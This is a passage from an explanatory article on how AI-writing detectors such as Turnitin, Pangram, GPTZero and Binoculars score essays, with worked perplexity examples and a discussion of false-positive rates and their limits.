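# False positives in AI-writing detectors such as Turnitin, and whether uploading an essay to a chatbot affects later checks

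## What do Turnitin and similar tools check?

Universities and schools have for decades used plagiarism checkers to look for copied passages in student essays. Since 2023 many have added AI-writing detectors, which estimate whether a chatbot such as ChatGPT produced a text. Turnitin sells both kinds of check, and its report on an essay may show two percentages, each with its own highlighted passages. The similarity score is the share of the essay's words that match documents in Turnitin's collection. The AI score is an estimate of how much of the essay AI wrote or reworded, and the software makes it without comparing the essay with any particular document.

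Turnitin describes its similarity score and AI score as "completely independent". An essay copied whole from a library book can have a similarity score near 100% and an AI score of zero. A chatbot's essay can have a high AI score and a low similarity score, because its sentences may never have appeared anywhere before. Institutions pay separately for the AI check, and an administrator can switch it off.

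### The similarity score

Turnitin's text-matching software breaks a submitted essay into short phrases, gives each an identifier, and looks for the same phrases in three collections: current and archived web pages, published journals and periodicals, and a repository of papers that students submitted earlier. Searching for exact strings of three or four words would catch verbatim copying but miss light rewording, so the software records which word fragments occur in a document and in what order, skipping very common words such as "the" and "and". Turnitin's *The Detection is in the Details* describes this method and calls the resulting record the document's fingerprint. Two documents that share a passage have partly matching fingerprints, and some of the match remains when a student replaces a few words.

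The similarity score is the number of matching words divided by the number of words in the essay. Properly quoted and cited passages count as matches, and bibliographies and stock phrases may too. Turnitin therefore tells students that it does not check for plagiarism and that the instructor has to judge what the matches mean. However, its April 2026 press release, *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range*, cites the 6–7% of student papers with similarity scores above 80% as evidence that "traditional" plagiarism persists, although a student who has already submitted a draft of the same paper can also get a score that high.

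### The AI score

Understanding an AI score requires knowing roughly how a chatbot writes. A chatbot uses a language model, a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). After "She poured the coffee into her", a model might give "cup" 50%, "mug" 35%, "thermos" 2% and "violin" almost nothing. These figures are invented, but it is typical for a few tokens to be likely and most to be very unlikely. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it to improve its predictions. The chatbot picks a token from the list, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Because it usually picks likely tokens, the finished passage tends to be a long run of them.

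A developer can also run a language model over any existing text and record how probable the model rated each word. People tend to make less predictable choices than chatbots do. Turnitin says human writing is "inconsistent and idiosyncratic", which makes the next word harder to guess, and that it trained its detector on examples of both kinds of writing to pick up the difference. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, lists word choice, punctuation and sentence construction among the other clues. He adds that detectors weigh these habits across a whole piece, so a single em dash is not enough to show that a chatbot wrote it.

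These differences are matters of degree. People also pick likely words when they write conventional sentences about conventional subjects, and the words don't show who picked them. A flag means that the text resembles the detector's examples of AI writing more than its examples of human writing.

### One essay, both results

Suppose a student submits a 1,000-word essay with 40 sentences. The second paragraph, 120 words long, is copied word for word from Wikipedia without quotation marks or a citation. The fourth paragraph, ten sentences long, is the student's own work, but the detector flags every sentence.

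The Similarity Report shows 12%. The Wikipedia paragraph is highlighted, with a number that links to a "source card" in the side panel. According to Turnitin's *Overview of the new Similarity Report experience*, the card gives the type of collection, the source's name, the percentage of the essay that matches it and the number of matching words. It also files the match under one of four headings, here "Not Cited or Quoted". If the student had added a citation but no quotation marks, the heading would have been "Missing Quotations". The instructor can expand the card, open the web address and compare the two passages side by side.

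The University of Chichester's guide *Turnitin Originality (similarity) report* cautions that the source displayed for a match may not be the one the student used. Many websites copy Wikipedia, for example, so the software may list several sources for the same words. It puts the one with the most matching words first and, where sources match exactly the same words, ranks web pages above publications and publications above student papers. A wrong source hardly affects the main finding, since the words demonstrably existed somewhere else.

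For the fourth paragraph, the instructor opens a separate tab, "AI Writing". It shows 25%, because the model labelled ten of the 40 sentences as AI. Those sentences are highlighted in blue, and a bar shows where they fall in the essay. There is no source card, web address or second passage to compare, because the software never found one. If the student says "I wrote that", the instructor can't use the report to check. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* warns instructors that the model may misidentify human writing and that its result should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

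With seven flagged sentences instead of ten, the essay in the example would have scored 17.5%, and the instructor would have seen only "*%". Turnitin shows neither a number nor highlights for scores from 1% to 19% because its tests found more errors in that range. It gives no AI score to essays with fewer than 300 words of continuous prose.

Turnitin's documentation is unclear about whether students can see the AI report. Its FAQ states that they cannot, though an instructor can download the report and share it with them. Its instructor guide, however, describes a way to give students direct access.

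### False positives, misses and thresholds

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human-written text that it flags as AI-written, and a miss is an AI-written text that it fails to flag. The table shows the results of an imaginary detector on 200 essays whose authorship is known.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human-written essays | 2 (false positives) | 98 |
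| 100 AI-written essays | 85 (detected) | 15 (misses) |

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags, here 2 in 100, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of AI-written essays that it flags, here 85%. The chance that a flagged essay is human-written is a separate figure, the share of human-written essays among all flagged essays, which is 2 of 87 in this table. It would change with a different mix of human and AI essays, even if the detector stayed the same.

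Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text or sentence. If the vendor raises it, the detector might flag only one human essay but catch only 70 of the AI essays. Lowering it catches more AI essays but flags more human ones. A vendor can therefore make either kind of error as rare as it likes by accepting more of the other, so a false-positive rate means little without the detection rate at the same threshold.

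Turnitin applies a threshold twice. It counts a sentence as AI-written if the sentence's score passes a certain level, and it shows a percentage for the whole essay only if at least 20% of the sentences are counted this way. Below 20%, it shows an asterisk instead of a number. The company's main accuracy claim is a false-positive rate under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". Since fully human documents contain no AI writing, this phrase makes sense only if the 20% refers to the score. A human-written essay with a few wrongly flagged sentences would then get an asterisk and not count as an error. Turnitin says it misses some AI writing to keep the false-positive rate low, so an essay it scores at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

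THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* reported in May 2023 that Turnitin put its false-positive rate at around 4% for single sentences and under 1% for whole documents. Both figures can be correct because an essay can contain a wrongly flagged sentence or two and stay below the level at which the whole document counts as flagged.

### Human, AI-edited and AI-written text

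The table sorted essays into human and AI, but real essays often fit neither category. A student may write a draft and have a chatbot correct the grammar, smooth the style or rewrite a weak paragraph. The resulting AI-edited text ranges from a draft with a few corrected commas to a page that keeps the student's ideas but almost none of their wording.

Turnitin defines a false positive as fully human-written text that its detector flags as AI-generated, and its AI score is meant to cover text that AI tools "generated or modified". If a chatbot rewords a student's own draft and the result is flagged, the flag therefore doesn't count toward Turnitin's false-positive rate. The student may feel falsely accused, and may be right that the thinking was their own, but the published 1% rate covers only people who used no AI at all.

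If a student pastes two sentences from a chatbot into an essay they otherwise wrote themselves, the detector may also flag the neighbouring sentences. In 2023, Turnitin found that 54% of its wrongly flagged sentences were directly beside AI writing, 26% were two sentences away, 10% were three away, and the remaining 10% were not near any. Wrongly flagged sentences in a mixed essay count towards the sentence-level false positive rate, but the essay doesn't count towards the document-level rate because it is partly AI-written. An instructor who assumes the chatbot wrote exactly the sentences highlighted in blue will sometimes blame a student for the wrong ones.

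NPR describes a June 2026 study in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* that ran four widely used detectors on 160 academic papers in four groups: entirely human, entirely AI, a combination of the two, and AI text that a person had rewritten. Pangram, the most consistent of the four detectors, detected AI in 37 of the 40 combined papers and 37 of the 40 rewritten ones. The study did not include human drafts polished by AI, the case that worries many students most.

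### The products and their history

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and detectors followed within weeks. Edward Tian, then a student at Princeton, put GPTZero online in January 2023. OpenAI published its own detector at the end of that month and withdrew it later that year because it was not accurate enough. Zerlo's *Turnitin AI Detection*, a vendor's blog post, also mentions the withdrawal. On 4 April 2023, Turnitin added an AI score to a report that instructors already used. According to Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Capabilities*, an early guide, the first version handled only English, and the company had trained it on text from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the models behind the first ChatGPT.

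In its first six weeks, Turnitin's detector processed 38.5 million submissions and gave 3.5% of them an AI score above 80%. Instructors complained mainly about false positives, and Turnitin responded by raising the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and putting an asterisk beside scores under 20%. It stopped showing those low scores in July 2024. By October 2026 the detector also covered Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, Turkish, German and Dutch, and the company had rebuilt the English version to place the boundaries between human and AI passages more accurately. The newest chatbot models on its published English list date from March 2026.

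High scores have become much more common. According to Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026), 19.4% of submissions in American higher education have an AI score above 80%. This is only roughly comparable with the 2023 figure, which covered all submissions and came from an earlier version of the detector. Both figures also include human writing flagged by mistake and leave out AI writing the detector missed.

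Turnitin's main rivals in late 2026 are GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram. A Turnitin score of 25% is the share of sentences flagged as AI-written, whereas some detectors report the estimated likelihood that a text came from AI. A score of 98% on that second scale does not mean that AI wrote 98% of the words.

Detectors have also spread beyond the classroom, and some editors and clients use them to screen writing. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw submitted a sample to a prospective client and learned by email that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word and believes she lost the larger job because of the result, but the client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not screen manuscripts with a detector, although he told NPR that monthly submissions had roughly doubled from about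 1,100 by February 2023 and that he had to close submissions for a time.

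## How does a detector turn an essay into a score?

AI-writing detectors work in one of two ways. A zero-shot detector uses a language model to estimate how probable each word in the essay is, then combines those probabilities into one number. Its developers do not train it on texts labelled "human" or "AI". A trained classifier learns to tell the two apart from a large number of labelled examples. Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram all sell trained classifiers. University researchers have published several zero-shot detectors in full, which makes it easier to see how they turn predictability into a score.

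### Perplexity, worked on four tokens

A zero-shot detector uses a language model, called its scoring model, to give each token of the essay a probability based on the tokens before it. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, Chen and Khisti (2026) convert each probability into a "surprisal", its negative logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit.

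The average surprisal over the whole text is the log-perplexity:

$$\log_2 \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here L is the number of tokens, x_i is the token at position i, and p is that token's probability under the scoring model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this average. The table shows the calculation for two invented texts of four tokens each.

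| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | | |
| Text A, surprisal in bits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| Text B, probability | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.03125 | | |
| Text B, surprisal in bits | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

A perplexity of 8 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. In text A, each was about as hard to predict as a choice among three or four. The simplest zero-shot detector would set a threshold between the two, say at 5, and flag text A because its perplexity is below that. Low perplexity points to AI, whereas on Turnitin high scores do. A real essay has hundreds or thousands of tokens, so one odd word choice changes the average very little.

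An essay's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. The detector's developer rarely knows which chatbot a student might have used, and the leading companies keep their models private, so the developer measures perplexity with a freely available model instead. Chen and Khisti, for instance, use GPT-2 Large, a small and old model, to detect text from much newer ones, including GPT-5. A sentence that is very likely under the chatbot's model may be less likely under the substitute. Low perplexity therefore means that the text is predictable to the particular model used.

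### The capybara problem

Even with a good scoring model, raw perplexity misjudges some texts because it depends on the subject as well as the writer's habits. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and it wrote a paragraph about "Dr. Capy Cosmos," who studies black holes. The paragraph is quite predictable given the request, but a detector has only the paragraph. Without the request, the subject is unexpected, and the paragraph's log-perplexity of 2.20 was well above the average for both human and machine texts. A detector that relied on perplexity alone would have classified it as human.

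A perplexity threshold can also cause false positives, because people sometimes write predictable text. Nearly any person or machine would continue "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6". Similarly, a student who describes a standard laboratory procedure in the standard words produces predictable text, and could not describe the procedure less predictably.

Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by estimating how predictable any model-written text would be at the same points in the essay. It uses two models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, which is Falcon-7B trained further to follow instructions. Falcon-7B-Instruct is the scoring model and supplies the ordinary log-perplexity. At each position, Binoculars also takes Falcon-7B's probabilities for every possible next token and calculates how unlikely a token drawn from them would be, on average, under Falcon-7B-Instruct.

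Take a single position, after "She poured the coffee into her". Suppose that both models give "cup" 0.5, "mug" 0.25, "glass" 0.125 and "thermos" 0.125. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the average, weighted by how often each word would come up, is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

This is the baseline for that position. A writer who chose "cup" (1 bit) came in below it, and a writer who chose "thermos" (3 bits) came in above it. Averaging the baselines over all positions gives the log cross-perplexity:

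$$\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} q_i(v)\,\log p_i(v)$$

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary, q_i(v) is the probability that Falcon-7B gives token v at position i, and p_i(v) is the probability that Falcon-7B-Instruct gives it. The Binoculars score is the first quantity divided by the second:

$$B = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}}$$

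Human texts score around 1 on average, and a score below 0.901 counts as machine-written. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Its words were surprising, but a model writing at those points would have been expected to produce even more surprising ones.

The correction can reverse the verdicts on texts A and B. Suppose text A comes from the student's laboratory report, where the baseline is only 1.8 bits. Its score is 1.75 / 1.8, or 0.97, so Binoculars doesn't flag it. Suppose text B is a chatbot's answer to a strange request, with a baseline of 4 bits. Its score is 3 / 4, or 0.75, so Binoculars flags it, although its perplexity is more than twice text A's.

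In Hans and colleagues' tests, the division greatly improved detection. They set each method's threshold to flag only one human text in 10,000. On student essays, Falcon's perplexity alone then detected 78% of the ChatGPT texts, and Binoculars detected 98%. On news articles, the figures were 65% and 95%. The threshold of 0.901 is less strict. They chose it to classify the most texts correctly on reference collections with equal numbers of human and machine texts, which treats a false accusation and a miss as equally bad.

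Hans and colleagues state that a low score means a similar language model could easily have produced the text. Random strings of tokens score about 1.35, well into the human range, because no language model would write them. The US Constitution is scored as machine-written because the models have more or less memorized it.

### Zero-shot detectors and newer chatbots

Other zero-shot detectors use the same probabilities in different ways. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a text, swapping in words that a second model suggests, and compares their probabilities with the original's. If the original is clearly more probable than the copies, a model probably wrote it. DetectGPT also misclassified the capybara paragraph as human, giving it a score of 0.14, just under the threshold of 0.17.

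Chen and Khisti use the order of the surprisals, which an average loses. They observed that chatbots tend to follow a surprising token with a very predictable one more often than people do. Their detector sorts surprisals into a few levels, from predictable to highly surprising, and counts how often a text moves from one level to another. It then checks whether the counts are closer to those of 300 human texts or 300 machine texts. This method needs far fewer example texts than a trained classifier does.

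Binoculars does poorly on text from newer chatbots. Hans and colleagues themselves found in March 2024 that it missed 75 of 129 texts by GPT-4, or 58%, but only 4 of 129 by Google's Gemini. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested it on texts from four chatbot models of late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars detected 42% of the AI essays, 22% of the AI creative writing, and none of the AI scientific abstracts. Given one AI abstract and one human abstract, it rated the AI one as more machine-like only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

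Most of the paper's writers work or have worked for GPTZero, which competes with the detectors in the comparison, and they ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models from 2023 instead of its usual Falcon pair. Still, their explanation that the scoring models are too old to rate the newest chatbots' writing as predictable is plausible and fits the earlier result for GPT-4. Newer scoring models might recover some of the loss. A zero-shot detector doesn't need retraining, but its scoring model has to be replaced as chatbots change.

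### How a classifier learns the difference

A trained classifier starts without any rule about predictability. It is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that takes in a text and outputs a number between 0 and 1. At first this number is meaningless. The developers feed in a text they know is AI-written, and the training procedure measures how far the output falls short of 1 and adjusts all the values slightly to raise it. For a human-written text, it adjusts them to lower the output towards 0. After hundreds of thousands of these steps, the outputs for the two groups have moved apart, and the developers choose a threshold between them.

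The network learns whatever differences separate the human and AI examples, including accidental ones. Adam and colleagues describe a public collection of scientific papers in which the human texts are all in lower case with spaces before the commas, while the AI texts have normal capitals and spacing. A classifier trained on it could reach high accuracy by checking for capital letters, but would then be useless on a real essay. Much of the work in building a detector is therefore choosing the examples.

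Pangram has described this work in the most detail. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the company's two founders start with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that almost none could have been written by a chatbot. Product and business reviews make up 15 million of them, books 7 million and scientific papers 3 million. Student writing accounts for 23,000, less than 0.1%.

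Emi and Spero generate the AI essays for training with "mirror prompts". Given a student's essay, they ask a chatbot for a good title for it, then for an essay with that title and about the same length. If the topics and lengths didn't match, the network might learn which subjects chatbots tend to write about or how long their essays usually are. Sometimes the prompt also includes the opening sentences of the student's essay, which makes the chatbot's style closer to the student's and the pair harder to tell apart. They also remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay about", since otherwise the network would learn little beyond those phrases.

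Accuracy levelled off surprisingly early, at around 40,000 examples for each type of writing, and even with 100,000 the network could not get above 98%. Emi and Spero attribute this to most examples being easy. Once the network can recognize an ordinary restaurant review, another thousand like it produce almost no error, so the network barely adjusts.

Their remedy was to look for the human texts that the network gets wrong:

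1. Train a first version on 40,000 examples per type of writing.
2. Run it over the pool of human documents and collect those that it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 per type.
3. Generate an AI mirror of each one.
4. Add both the human texts and their mirrors to the training examples and train again.
5. Repeat until a new version is no better than the last.

In machine learning, this is called hard negative mining, where "negative" means human, the correct result for these texts. If the developers added only the wrongly flagged human texts, the network could learn to classify everything on those subjects or in that style as human. Pairing each one with its AI mirror makes the network learn a finer difference between the two.

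Emi and Spero kept about 4 million human documents out of the mining to use as a test. After mining, the false-positive rate on these documents fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, or from about one in 44 to one in 5,000. The rate for Wikipedia articles fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. The evidence is weaker for essays. Student writing got no mining rounds of its own because there were too few examples. Emi and Spero's table shows the false-positive rate for student writing falling from 0.75% to 0.04%, but they write that performance there did not change. The set-aside documents also came from the same sources as the training documents. Adam and colleagues, who build a competing classifier in much the same way, warn that such tests give overly optimistic results.

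### From windows to a document score

A classifier can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so it handles a long document in pieces. Pangram's software divides the document into segments called "windows", gives each one an AI probability, and then combines them into a label for the whole, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Users have some choice in how to turn the windows into one percentage. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) ran books through Pangram 3.3 chapter by chapter and scored each book by the share of its windows with any label other than "Human Written". It classed books above 25% as "substantial AI". This method counts a window labeled AI-assisted the same as one labeled AI-written.

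Developers also decide which texts their detector is for. The current version, Pangram 4.1, has a model card, a document that sets out its intended use. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the card excludes AI translations and reference sections and warns that extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors. Someone who pastes in a thesis with 20 pages of references can get a percentage that Pangram's developers don't stand behind.

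Two classifiers trained on different examples will draw the boundary between human and AI writing in different places. The newspaper researchers took 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human, and ran them through GPTZero, counting its "mixed" verdicts as AI. The tools agreed on 882 articles. GPTZero disagreed with 108 of Pangram's 500 AI labels and 10 of its 500 human labels. Most of the disagreement came from Pangram being readier to call a text AI, but the comparison can't show which tool was right because nobody knew for certain who had written the articles.

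### What GPTZero discloses

In GPTZero's own account, published in February 2026, Adam and colleagues describe a neural network trained on about 28 million labelled documents. These include 16 million news documents, 8 million web articles, 1.25 million academic texts and 234,000 essays. The company collects public datasets and generates AI texts with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. When users dispute results, it groups the disputed documents by type to find the kinds of writing on which the detector does badly, then gathers more examples of them. This serves a similar purpose to Pangram's mining, but the errors come from user complaints, which may be wrong.

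GPTZero classifies a document as human, AI or mixed, and its AI group has subgroups, including one for human drafts that AI has polished. Adam and colleagues argue that with only human and AI groups, a score of 50% is ambiguous. It might mean a high probability that AI wrote half of the text, or a 50% probability that AI wrote all of it. With a mixed group, the tool can report that a document is probably mixed and also show which sentences AI probably wrote.

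The network produces the document result and the sentence results together. During training, the company adds up two penalties, one for getting the document wrong and one for getting individual sentences wrong, and adjusts the network to reduce the total. After the network runs, another step converts its three raw probabilities into the ones users see, partly to reduce false positives. Another feature, Deep Scan, estimates how much each sentence pushed the document towards "AI". A sentence can look AI-written on its own but have little effect on the document result, or the reverse.

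Outsiders can read an outline of how GPTZero works, but they can't rebuild it because the company keeps secret the network's design, its settings, and the prompts used to generate AI texts.

### One essay through Turnitin

Turnitin also uses a trained classifier. The company has published enough to show how it processes an essay, but not enough to calculate a score. Suppose that in November 2026 a student submits a 1,900-word file in English. It contains a title, four headings, a short bulleted list, a table of figures, a page of references, and 1,400 words of ordinary paragraphs, made up of 56 sentences.

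The software first checks that the file is a .docx, .pdf, .txt or .rtf of less than 100 MB and no more than 30,000 words. It then removes whatever it predicts is not a real sentence: lists, headings, references, data tables, formulas and code. Here this leaves the 56 sentences, which contain well over the minimum of 300 words, so the essay gets a score. A 500-word file with 250 words in bullet points would get two grey dashes instead, because only 250 words would remain.

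Next, the model gives each of the 56 sentences a score between 0 and 1. It scores each sentence "in context with the surrounding text", so the same sentence can score differently in two essays. A plain statement such as "The experiment had three stages" gives little information about its author, so much of its score probably depends on the sentences around it.

Turnitin counts a sentence as AI if its score passes a fixed level, which the company does not publish. If 14 of the essay's 56 sentences pass, the AI score is 14 / 56, or 25%. If only ten pass, the score is 17.9%, and the instructor sees only the asterisk, which for this essay could mean one to ten flagged sentences.

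The calculation discards several things that an instructor might assume are in the percentage.

- **Length.** It counts sentences, so a sentence of eight words weighs the same as one of fifty. If the 14 flagged sentences average 40 words, they make up 560 of the 1,400 words, or 40% of the prose, although the AI score is 25%.
- **Certainty.** If the level were 0.5, a sentence scoring 0.51 would count exactly as much as one scoring 0.99, and one scoring 0.49 would count for nothing. An AI score of 25% could come from 14 near-certain sentences or from 14 borderline ones, and the report would look the same.
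- **Text left out.** The percentage refers to the sentences that the software evaluated. In a 2,000-word laboratory report made up mostly of tables, calculations and lists, it might evaluate only 20. Five flagged sentences, perhaps 100 words, would then give the same 25%.

### How Turnitin's method has changed

Until October 2026 the English detector worked through larger pieces of text. Turnitin (2023) explained in an FAQ published around the launch that the detector cut an essay into segments of a few hundred words, about five to ten sentences. The segments overlapped so that the detector could judge each sentence in several contexts, which helped it find where AI writing began and ended. An essay only just long enough for a score might fill a single segment, with no overlap. Turnitin warned that the prediction would then be mostly "all or nothing", and that the detector might flag an entire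 essay when a person had written half of it.

That warning is still in Turnitin's FAQ, but it may be left over from an earlier model. The October 2026 model scores individual sentences in context and is designed specifically for the points where human and AI writing meet. Turnitin has not explained whether the warning still applies to very short essays.

Turnitin's release notes page, *AI writing detection model*, records many of the smaller changes in between. The table lists the main ones for English.

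| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Turnitin adjusts its treatment of the first and last few sentences, where it had seen more false positives, often in generic introductions and conclusions |
| August 2023 | The detector starts to process prose inside tables and leaves out bibliographies, which it had occasionally flagged |
| December 2023 | It begins to look for AI text that a "word spinner", a tool that replaces words with synonyms, has reworded |
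| August 2025 | It begins to look for AI text that has gone through a "bypasser", a tool meant to make it seem human |
| October 2025 and February 2026 | Two updates aim to catch more AI writing while keeping false positives low |
| August 2026 | Reports stop showing AI-paraphrased text as a separate category |
| October 2026 | A new model scores sentences in context |

A white paper by Turnitin (2024) names two deep-learning models that the detector used at the time, AIW-2 and AIR-1. Until August 2026, reports highlighted text in purple if the software classified it as AI-written and then AI-paraphrased, and in blue if it classified it as other AI writing. Reports now use blue for both, so an instructor can no longer tell from the colour whether the software classified the text as AI-paraphrased. The detectors for other languages use separate models, so a change to the English detector is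 little evidence that they have changed.

When Turnitin changes its model, an essay keeps its old AI score unless someone submits it again. A student who hands in a draft before an update and the final version after it can therefore get scores from two different models. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that the October 2025 update could change scores in this way. A rise from an asterisk to 24% may mean that the student used a chatbot between the two versions, or that Turnitin released a new model in that time. To tell which, an instructor would have to resubmit the draft and compare two scores from the same model.

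### What Turnitin does not publish

For anyone who wants to check a result, the most important detail Turnitin withholds is the score at which it flags a sentence. It doesn't show the individual sentence scores either, so nobody outside the company can tell how close a flagged sentence came to passing as human. Turnitin says that its network is a transformer, the design that chatbots also use, and that it was trained on AI writing and on authentic academic writing from many regions and subjects, including work by second-language learners. It does not give the number of training texts, the share of each group, or the full design. It also withholds the names of the paraphrasing and bypassing tools it can detect, saying that a list would help students to avoid them. Outsiders therefore can't use the company's own materials to repeat the tests behind its claim that it wrongly flags fewer than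 1% of human documents.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public model would let a cheating student reword an essay until the score dropped. Pangram and GPTZero also withhold important details. But secrecy also harms honest students, who cannot find out why their essays were flagged.

### Does Turnitin measure "perplexity and burstiness"?

Many guides for students and teachers explain every detector in terms of perplexity and burstiness. Burstiness is the variation of perplexity across a text. A person may write a predictable sentence and then a surprising one, whereas perplexity tends to vary less in a chatbot's writing. This explanation comes from the original version of GPTZero, which Emi and Spero note used both measures. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) still presents GPTZero this way, but GPTZero now describes its detector as a trained classifier.

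Turnitin's model learned many statistical patterns from its examples and uses them together. Turnitin says that nobody programmed it to evaluate perplexity, burstiness or any other single measure. The same FAQ also says that its classifiers learned to detect differences in word probability between human and AI writing, which sounds a lot like perplexity. The two statements are compatible because predictable wording helps distinguish the AI examples from the human ones, so a network trained on them will probably respond to it in some form. But the network never calculates the formula above, has no perplexity threshold, and may respond to features that perplexity doesn't capture.

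A free perplexity calculator measures how predictable an essay is to the calculator's own scoring model, so a high perplexity would not show that Turnitin had flagged the essay by mistake. Advice to mix long and short sentences has a similar flaw, although it has some basis, since Turnitin acknowledges that its false positives sometimes involve text with little structural variation. Turnitin also says that it may not be able to explain an individual prediction feature by feature, so an instructor can't tell a student that an essay was flagged because its sentences were too even.

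## How often is human writing flagged?

Turnitin claims that fewer than 1 in 100 documents written entirely by people get an AI score of 20% or more. It has made similar claims since before the detector's launch. In early 2023, Times Higher Education's *Turnitin announces AI detector with '97 per cent accuracy'* quoted the company as saying that, in its own laboratory tests, the detector identified 97% of writing by ChatGPT and GPT-3, with a false-positive rate below 1 in 100. Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, wrote in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* that Turnitin had concentrated on keeping this rate low to avoid false accusations against students.

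Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported that its detector was performing differently in real use than in the laboratory. The company ran 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT through the detector and found that errors were more common when the score was below 20%. It did not know why. It then limited its claim of a 1% false positive rate to documents scoring above 20%, so it kept that figure partly by excluding the range where it had found more errors.

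### What a test on old papers can show

Before each new release, Turnitin now tests its detector on more than 700,000 papers that students submitted before ChatGPT existed. People almost certainly wrote these papers, so nearly every flag is a false positive. The large sample also makes the measured rate precise. If the detector flagged 7,000 of 700,000 papers, the rate would be 1%, give or take about 0.02 percentage points. If it flagged one of 100 papers, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 5%.

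A test on papers from 2019 can't show how often the detector flags work that students write themselves today. Students may since have picked up phrases from the chatbot text they read every day, and their teachers may have changed the assignments. Either change could have made human writing look more like AI writing.

The 1% is also an average over many kinds of writing. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of papers in most courses but 5% in the remaining courses, which produce a tenth of all papers, the overall rate would be 0.95%. Turnitin's claim would be true, but students in the second group would face ten times the risk.

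A student's chance of being falsely flagged at least once grows with each essay. If each of 40 essays in a degree had a 1% chance of a false flag, and the errors were unrelated, about a third of honest students would get at least one. At 0.2% per essay, about 8% would. If the errors instead tend to fall on the same students, fewer students get a false flag, but those students get several.

### The 4% figure for sentences

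Turnitin's other widely quoted number is a sentence-level false-positive rate of about 4%, from May 2023. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* defines it as the likelihood that a sentence highlighted as AI-written is really human-written. The 4% is therefore a share of highlighted sentences, unlike the document-level false-positive rate, which is a share of human-written documents.

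The share of highlighted sentences that people wrote can differ greatly from the share of human-written sentences that the detector highlights. Suppose a college's essays contain a million human-written sentences, and the detector highlights 100,000 sentences, 4,000 of them written by people. Then 4% of the highlighted sentences are mistakes, but the detector has wrongly highlighted only 0.4% of the human-written ones.

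An instructor can't apply the 4% to a single essay either, because it is an average over all highlighted sentences, most of which are in essays that AI helped write. If a student wrote the whole essay, every highlighted sentence is a mistake.

### Commercial detectors on 1,992 human texts

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai) and an open detector that OpenAI had trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Their 1,992 human texts all dated from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They then had four chatbot models from 2024 and 2025 write texts of similar length on the same topics.

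In the table, a text counts as flagged if it scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is for Claude Opus 4, the chatbot model whose texts the commercial detectors missed most often overall.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Claude Opus 4 texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 2.2% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 2.9% |
| Open detector trained on GPT-2 text | 95.0% | 0.6% |

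GPTZero flagged 14 human texts, or 0.71%. Pangram flagged none, but with a sample of this size, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Originality.ai flagged very few human texts at this threshold but missed more than a third of Claude's. The open detector flagged almost everything, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it can distinguish AI writing from human writing.

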